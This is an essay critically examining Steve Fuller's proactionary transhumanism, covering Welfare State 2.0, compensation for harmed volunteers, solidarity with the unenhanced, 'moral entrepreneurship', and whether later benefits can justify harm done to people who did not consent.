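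Fuller partly blames the philosopher John Rawls for the welfare state's defensive image. Rawls asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. As Fuller reads him, they would make sure that their fate was not too bad, even if that limited how well they and others could do. Fuller objects that people who reason this way face uncertainty with fear rather than hope. Fuller is a little unfair to Rawls, who allows any inequality that improves the position of the worst off, and who later criticised the ordinary welfare state for leaving too much property in too few hands.

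The alternative is now called Welfare State 2.0, a welfare state that supports risk-taking and compensates people harmed by it, instead of mainly protecting people from risk. Fuller says that only entrepreneurs are currently allowed to be openly proactionary, and only to make money. He wants to spread their attitude to everyone. In the 2012 column he imagines the state as a giant venture capitalist.

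Fuller also thinks somebody has to monitor the experiments and publish the results, including the bad ones. He applies the same requirement to "seasteading", a plan to put research ships just outside territorial waters, where volunteers could join experiments that ethics boards on land would refuse. He thinks the plan can meet its scientific aims only if all the outcomes enter the public domain.

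Finally, in Fuller's model, the people who gain from risky experiments compensate those who are harmed. In the 2014 article, Fuller asks for adequate compensation, "if not restitution", for those harmed, but does not say where the money comes from. The critic David Budtz Pedersen explains the funding most clearly in *Who Should Govern the Welfare State 2.0?* (2013), where he describes Fuller's model as redistributing the benefits of the experiments through taxation and compensation.

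Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 volunteers try an enhancement, and that 900 of them gain 20 units of well-being each while 100 lose 100 units each. To compensate the losers in full, the state has to take 10,000 of the 18,000 units gained, or about 56%. Each winner keeps nearly 9 units, and each loser ends up where they started. People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance could agree to that because nobody ends up worse off, so the scheme is closer to Rawls than Fuller suggests.

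But whether the gains can cover the losses depends heavily on how often the enhancement fails. Even if the state taxed away all the gains, it could compensate at most 166 losers. Nobody knows the failure rate of a really new treatment beforehand. A state that backed many experiments could use the profits of one to cover the losses of another, as a venture capitalist does, although venture capitalists don't repay the founders whose companies fail. The harm might also take decades to appear, by which time the winners could have spent their gains or left the country.

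### When the loss is death

Suppose now that the 100 losers die. The result then depends almost entirely on the value we assign to each death. At 100 units per death the experiment comes out ahead, as before, while at 1,000 units the losses are more than five times the gains. Governments do value lives in money when they plan roads, but they usually base the figure on what people will pay to reduce a small risk, which is a poor guide to what anyone would accept in exchange for dying. The scheme was attractive because compensation could put the losers back where they started. If a volunteer dies, compensation can support their family but can't restore the volunteer.

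Fuller says the largest and most difficult lesson of the 2014 article is that the value of life cannot be reduced to living it. He wants people to treat everything they value as negotiable, including their own lives. The state would drop the taboo that locates a life's value mainly in the body a person was born with, and would reward risk-takers in ways that keep their spirit alive. He says proactionaries do not want protection from the worst consequences of their actions, only recognition for having done as much as they could.

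Plenty of people care more about a cause or a child than about their own survival, and we honour soldiers and test pilots who died at work. But recognition does not compensate a volunteer who wanted to live. The volunteers' informed consent could justify the experiment, and Fuller measures progress by how "freely and knowledgeably" people accept greater risks. That standard is hard to meet. David and Meredith complain that Fuller and Lipinska would let everyone steer research by investing their money and bodies, regardless of how unequally informed they are. Someone who is poor or desperate may also agree to terms that a richer person would refuse.

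The species may be able to absorb 100 deaths, but each of those people loses everything, which the picture of humanity as a gambler hides. Fuller's later *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation* applies the same perspective on a much larger scale, taking up the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's question of how to rebuild humanity after a nuclear war has killed a quarter to a half of the world's population. Planning for recovery from a disaster is sensible, but a plan for the survivors doesn't compensate the dead or make the disaster an acceptable risk.

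### Solidarity between the enhanced and the unenhanced

Everyone in the illustration volunteered, but most people in Fuller's future might not. Pedersen imagines a society dividing into increasingly separate biological classes, with some people enhanced and others stuck in Humanity 1.0 because they can't afford the treatments. He asks what the basis of solidarity between the two groups would be if they no longer shared a biological condition. Pedersen published the comment in November 2013, after the two Humanity 2.0 books and before *The Proactionary Imperative*, so he was most likely criticizing the earlier books.

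Fuller proposes three political positions: biolibertarianism, bioegalitarianism and bioutilitarianism. If these terms have their usual meanings, their supporters would disagree about the 1,000 volunteers. A libertarian would let the winners keep their 20 units if everyone had consented. An egalitarian would want to narrow the gap between winners and losers, and between both groups and the people who could never afford to join. A utilitarian would approve of the experiment because it produces 8,000 more units than it destroys, and would care about compensation only if it raised the total. Fuller's model draws on all three by combining consent, redistribution and a wager on the overall result.

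Fuller wrote his 2014 article partly in response to Pedersen, but he doesn't answer the question in it. He comes closest when he says that people owe a debt to the innovators before them and should try to be worthy of the gift. That might explain why an enhanced person should be grateful to the volunteers whose injuries made the treatment safe, but not why the same person should support a neighbour who took no part.

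In *Human Being=Homo Sapiens*, Fuller (2014) uses "Welfare State 2.0" for policies that help any promising candidate, whether animal, machine or *Homo sapiens*, become a full "human citizen". Citizens would have reciprocal rights and duties, as members of a republic do, whatever their biology. He compares the process to joining the European Union, whose existing members monitor a candidate country and send it money while it catches up.

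This is a possible basis for solidarity, but every candidate has to earn the status of human by criteria that the existing members set. If those members are enhanced, they could set criteria that ordinary people fail, and being born *Homo sapiens* would not be enough. Fuller seems aware of this danger. In the second Breakthrough interview, he says that the fate of people who simply want to remain unenhanced, with the dignity that the Universal Declaration gives them, is a bigger threat than unemployment and the thing to watch.

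Pedersen's question also presupposes that solidarity depends on a shared biology. But people have often shown very little solidarity with other humans, and healthy taxpayers already support people whose bodies work very differently from theirs. They share risk with the people they support, because anyone can fall ill or have an accident. If enhancement removed those risks for some people, they would lose a selfish reason to pay into the common fund, and Fuller would need to give them another reason.

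In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Lipinska try to keep enhancement from being available only to the rich. As David and Meredith describe it, the book shifts the focus of left-wing politics from protection to an equal "right to enhance". People would hold intellectual property in their own genomes, and those with the same genetic condition could pool their interests and bargain together. David and Meredith welcome the aim but find the means paradoxical, because there seems little point in calling the pooled genes property if they pass straight into the public domain to keep companies out. Pooling would also give the most help to people whose genes somebody wants to study, who may not be the people who most need it.

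All of this requires governments that can act together. In the 2012 book, Fuller credits the converging technologies agenda with considerable global power, which an early reviewer thought premature. The reviewer accepted that the agenda had influenced policy in the United States and Europe, but argued that governments and other interests still pursued conflicting technology policies, even within single countries, and could not act together. This matters for compensation because a country that takes 56% of the gains from enhancement will struggle to keep the people who gain if the country next door takes nothing.

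## The ethics of moral entrepreneurship

A state that compensates people for failed experiments treats their injuries as a loss, but Fuller thinks suffering can also be an investment. He builds this idea on the theology of his 2011 book, whose closing chapter is about how to "suffer smart" in the twenty-first century.

### How to suffer smart

Fuller takes literally the idea that enhancement brings people closer to God (*In Search of Humanity 2.0's Moral Horizon*, 2011), again relying on Duns Scotus's doctrine. When students in Texas questioned him for Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues' *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* (2014), he summed up the doctrine by saying that we are good and knowing in the same sense as God, but to a lesser degree. Someone who became more intelligent through gene therapy would therefore move up a scale with God at the top.

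Suffering is the traditional obstacle to understanding God's point of view, and theodicy is the attempt to explain why a good and powerful God would allow so much of it. A follower of Aquinas can say that God's goodness differs in kind from ours and leave God's reasons a mystery. For a follower of Scotus, those reasons must be ones a good human could also accept, so a sufficiently enhanced human might discover them and act on them.

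The doctrine can also count against God. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1865 that he would call no being good who was not good in the sense we use for other people. If "good" has only one meaning, and a human ruler who allowed plagues would be wicked, we have as much reason to stop calling God good as to imitate him.

Fuller regards welfare states and socialist states as secular ways of closing the gap with God, since they relieve suffering through collective action and might even complete creation. He says they also recycle evil as good by spreading harms as well as benefits more equally, which gives people a sense of shared fate they might otherwise lack. Wartime rationing is perhaps the clearest example. But a government that rations food during a blockade is distributing a hardship it didn't cause, which is very different from causing one.

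The chapter ends with the biblical prophets, who praised perseverance, and with Thomas Malthus, the clergyman whose theory of population led to Darwin's theory of natural selection. Fuller finds in Malthus the idea that all living things are rough drafts of some higher being. In the rest of the book, he presents humanity as organised resistance to natural selection. The two ideas fit together badly, because a hospital, for example, resists selection by refusing to treat its patients as drafts.

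### The moral entrepreneur

In the ethics chapter of the 2012 book, Fuller defines moral entrepreneurship as "the fine art of recycling evil into good". Moral entrepreneurs exploit crises, including ones that somebody has "constructed". Mørch (2026), in *Man’s final conquest*, follows the chapter closely while comparing Fuller with the Christian writer C. S. Lewis. The abstract of Fuller's journal article *Never let a good crisis go to waste* (2012), published two months after the book, opens with the same definition, so the article is probably a good guide to the chapter's reasoning.

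Economists usually picture people as getting the most they can within fixed constraints, whereas entrepreneurs try to change the constraints. Fuller extends this entrepreneurial attitude from business to morality and calls the result "superutilitarianism", a mixture of utilitarianism and superhero stories. It treats all suffering as an investment in a greater sense of the good. Mørch points out that this is the opposite of Karl Popper's "negative utilitarianism", which puts reducing suffering first. Fuller's model superhero is Batman, who works outside the law and is willing to let things get worse for a while.

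Fuller's real examples are Robert McNamara, George Soros and Jeffrey Sachs. McNamara ran the American Defense Department during the Vietnam War and later the World Bank. Soros made a fortune betting against the pound and became a philanthropist, and Sachs advised post-communist governments on abrupt market reforms before campaigning against poverty. Fuller thinks such people are motivated by a debt to society, because they have caused unnecessary harm and in doing so acquired the skills to do a great deal of good. They also have to imagine themselves as instruments of God's will. He admits this would be scary if Christians influenced by Calvin hadn't long thought this way, but the precedent is not very reassuring, because some of those Christians did harm too.

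McNamara is a poor example of moral entrepreneurship. Remedios notes that many poor countries could not repay the World Bank's loans and that some of the governments receiving them were corrupt. Even if every loan had succeeded, the Vietnamese dead would have gained nothing, and helping some people does not compensate others for harm done to them. Fuller also calls the original harm "unnecessary". If the later good was possible without that harm, the harm was not worth causing.

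Mørch doubts that examples from economics tell us much about biotechnology, but finds the two steps of Fuller's general method more useful. The first is to separate what people ought to do from what they can do. It is much easier to forbid something while it seems impossible than to justify a ban once the technology exists. The moral entrepreneur therefore forces through an immoral innovation and waits for it to become normal. In vitro fertilisation went roughly this way, from scandal in the 1970s to routine medicine. But the lobotomy also became accepted, and won its inventor a Nobel Prize in 1949 before doctors gave it up, so acceptance doesn't show that an innovation was right.

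The second step is to get something good out of an apparently insoluble problem, as a by-product. It assumes what Fuller calls a "reversible" world, in which "no loss need to be permanent". In the article he says that a crisis, even a badly handled one, helps people to distinguish what is necessary in their lives from what is contingent, so that they can treat past damage as a chance to assert what really matters. This is plausible for habits and institutions. During the 2020 pandemic, many people discovered that they could do without commuting, and the offices that had closed could reopen, but the deaths from the disease were permanent.

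### Whose risk?

The idea of moral entrepreneurship combines three claims: that people may take risks with themselves, that they may impose risks on others, and that later use can redeem past harm.

An early reviewer of the 2012 book mainly described moral entrepreneurs as innovators who should be free to transform their own mental and physical powers without limits. The reviewer still saw social responsibility in Fuller's support for effective welfare policies. Many liberals would accept most of this account, but it doesn't fit Fuller's examples, since McNamara did not experiment on himself.

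Mørch also finds the second claim. The moral entrepreneur often takes risks on the community's behalf, and may cause a crisis of values as well as exploit one. It is unclear how much harm this permits in the 2012 book. A situation "constructed" as a crisis might only be described as one, and upsetting people's values is not the same as injuring them. The bluntest passages Mørch quotes come from other books. In 2011, Fuller wrote that society may emerge stronger from suffering even if individuals die. In *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019), he writes that moral entrepreneurs treat the capacity to kill or do harm as an "underutilized societal resource".

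Mørch sees a contradiction here, because in the 2019 book Fuller also wants everyone to be free to be what they like, as long as they leave others the same freedom. Someone who dies for another person's innovation has lost that freedom. Fuller could avoid the contradiction by using only volunteers, but then he would have to give up the second claim.

The third claim has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, which almost nobody disputes, is that it can be right to use what was learned from a harm. Surgeons, for example, learned a great deal about reconstructing faces from soldiers wounded in the First World War, and it was right to use that knowledge. Superutilitarianism needs the strong version, in which the later benefit helps to justify the harm. Fuller states it openly in the 2019 book, where he says that the eventual benefits of a risky undertaking can justify it retrospectively.

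### Searle and Frodeman

In *The Terrifying Banality of Humanity 2.0*, his review for Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle reads the 2011 book as a metaphysical justification of evil and violence. He thinks "suffering smart" amounts to martyrdom, with people giving up their health and lives for the honour of speeding up research. The best evidence for his reading is a passage in which Fuller says the history of eugenics establishes that we should regard human beings as means of producing benefits and not as ends in themselves.

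Searle is less fair about Nazi Germany. In the passage he quotes, Fuller says that we must "envisage the prospect" of its reputation changing as the French Revolution's did, which may be a forecast rather than a hope. Still, if later benefits can justify earlier harm, it is hard to see how Fuller could rule out such a change in principle. Searle's underlying objection is that morality, unlike science, can't look at the world from above, because individuals can't be seen from that height.

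Searle is kinder to *The Proactionary Imperative*, which he calls the most morally anchored of Fuller's works that he has read. In Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, he says Fuller and Lipinska want to celebrate people who sacrifice themselves for medical progress, as we celebrate soldiers. He complains that they assume, without showing it, that looser rules on human experiments would speed up progress. If that were so, he says, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is crude, since both differed from the West in many other ways, but the burden of proof is surely on the people who want to loosen the rules. Searle also finds almost nothing in the book about protecting children, who can't volunteer.

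The philosopher Robert Frodeman, who taught the Texas students, raised the question of consent most directly in *Blank and Pitiless* (2020), a review of *Nietzschean Meditations*. He describes Fuller as believing that the industrial revolution harmed many people but that, in hindsight, everyone can agree it was worth it. Frodeman doubts that the workers who lost their lives to the mills would have agreed to be martyrs for future generations. He calls Fuller's attitude to suffering "Olympian" and adds that, since the atom bomb, a failed experiment could leave nobody to look back on it.

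### Fuller's defence

Fuller had already given the best reply to the point about the workers when he spoke with students in the 2014 dialogue. He told them that those who dare win, but that the winners may be others with whom we identify, now or in the future. Some mill workers surely did put up with hard lives for their children's sake, but only the workers themselves, not a factory owner, could make that identification.

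Fuller (2015) gives the more general defence in *Transhumanism as the Heir of Ethical Modernism*. He sides with Kant and Bentham against virtue ethics, which looks for guidance in human nature and tradition. In his view, humans have replaced God at the head of the moral order and may overhaul it, and an ethical theory that contradicts ordinary morality has at most a public relations problem. He takes Kant's "ought implies can" to mean that we must become the sort of people who can do what ethics demands, rather than, as it is usually read, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Enhancement is a way to become such people.

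But Fuller also says in the essay that any human should in principle be able to judge such changes, and that all should be able to agree to them. "All" includes the people who get hurt, so Frodeman's objection follows from Fuller's own standard. Fuller adds that an action is ethical because the agent takes responsibility for it regardless of the consequences. This is hard to reconcile with justifying the action afterwards by its benefits. It also doesn't address consent, since a person who accepts the blame for harming someone still didn't have permission.

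In *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference*, a reply to the critic William Lynch, Fuller (2016) defends theodicy and follows Leibniz in treating evil as a form of error. We can try to prevent errors, or let them happen and use them. Learning normally means using an error first and then preventing the next one, whereas natural selection only uses errors. On the learning model, the deaths in the mills were a reason to make factories safe and do not support letting similar deaths happen again.

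In the same article, Fuller explains that some Protestants came to value compassion only as a means of leaving sufferers believing that their plight serves a higher purpose, even if it never improves. People sometimes find such a purpose in their own suffering, but telling them that they ought to is different. Fuller also argues that the longer humanity beats the odds while taking greater risks, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing, even with "several significant hits along the way". But a gambler who had only been lucky could make the same argument, and only a species that has survived so far can make it about itself.

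Fuller goes furthest in *Tomorrow's Problem of Good and Evil* (2016). He says much of our morality assumes that death is permanent. If doctors could revive the dead, or engineers could give them a digital existence, killing might become an economic transaction in which the killer pays to restore the victim. That would make the world reversible for people as well as institutions. But nobody can do this yet, so the prospect can't justify deaths along the way. If it became possible, killing someone without their consent would still be wrong, just as taking a neighbour's car without asking is wrong even if you return it undamaged.

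### Consent after the fact

Fuller is less sure of himself in *The Trolley Problem and the Making of a Superhero for Transhuman Times* (Fuller, 2016). He imagines Pontius Pilate in Purgatory, working out what would have happened if he had spared Jesus. Pilate might discover that every alternative was worse, because none included the Resurrection. Fuller asks, but does not answer, whether Pilate would then have made the right decision even though he had no idea what he was doing.

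It seems better to judge the result and the decision separately. Christians can be glad of what followed and still blame Pilate, who condemned a man he thought innocent in order to keep the peace. In his reply to Lynch, Fuller says that Jesus's divinity lies in recognising and accepting his fate. So even in this example of evil turned to good, the victim agreed beforehand, and the story offers little support for sacrificing people who haven't agreed.

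The approval of those who benefit can't replace the consent of those who were sacrificed. Consent matters because people give up a claim of their own, such as the claim not to be injured, and their descendants can't give it up for them. The descendants' approval is also almost guaranteed. Most people alive today would not exist without the industrial revolution, so they are bound to be glad of it on the whole, however badly workers were treated. Their gladness may be evidence that the outcome was good, and it gives them a reason to honour the dead, but it can't show that anyone was entitled to sacrifice the workers.

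Governments impose some risks without asking each person, for example when they build roads. Fuller comes close to using this as a defence when he compares thinking about whole populations to an election, in which the majority binds the minority. It is a better defence than hindsight, because the people exposed to the risk can vote beforehand, usually share in the benefits and can vote the government out. Most British mill workers in the early nineteenth century had no vote, and a moral entrepreneur who acts first and waits for approval leaves people in much the same position.

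Even a vote would leave out future generations. Mørch borrows Lewis's point that a generation that redesigns its successors gains power over all of them. Parents already shape their children without asking. Children can reject much of their upbringing when they grow up, but they may not be able to undo a change to their genes.
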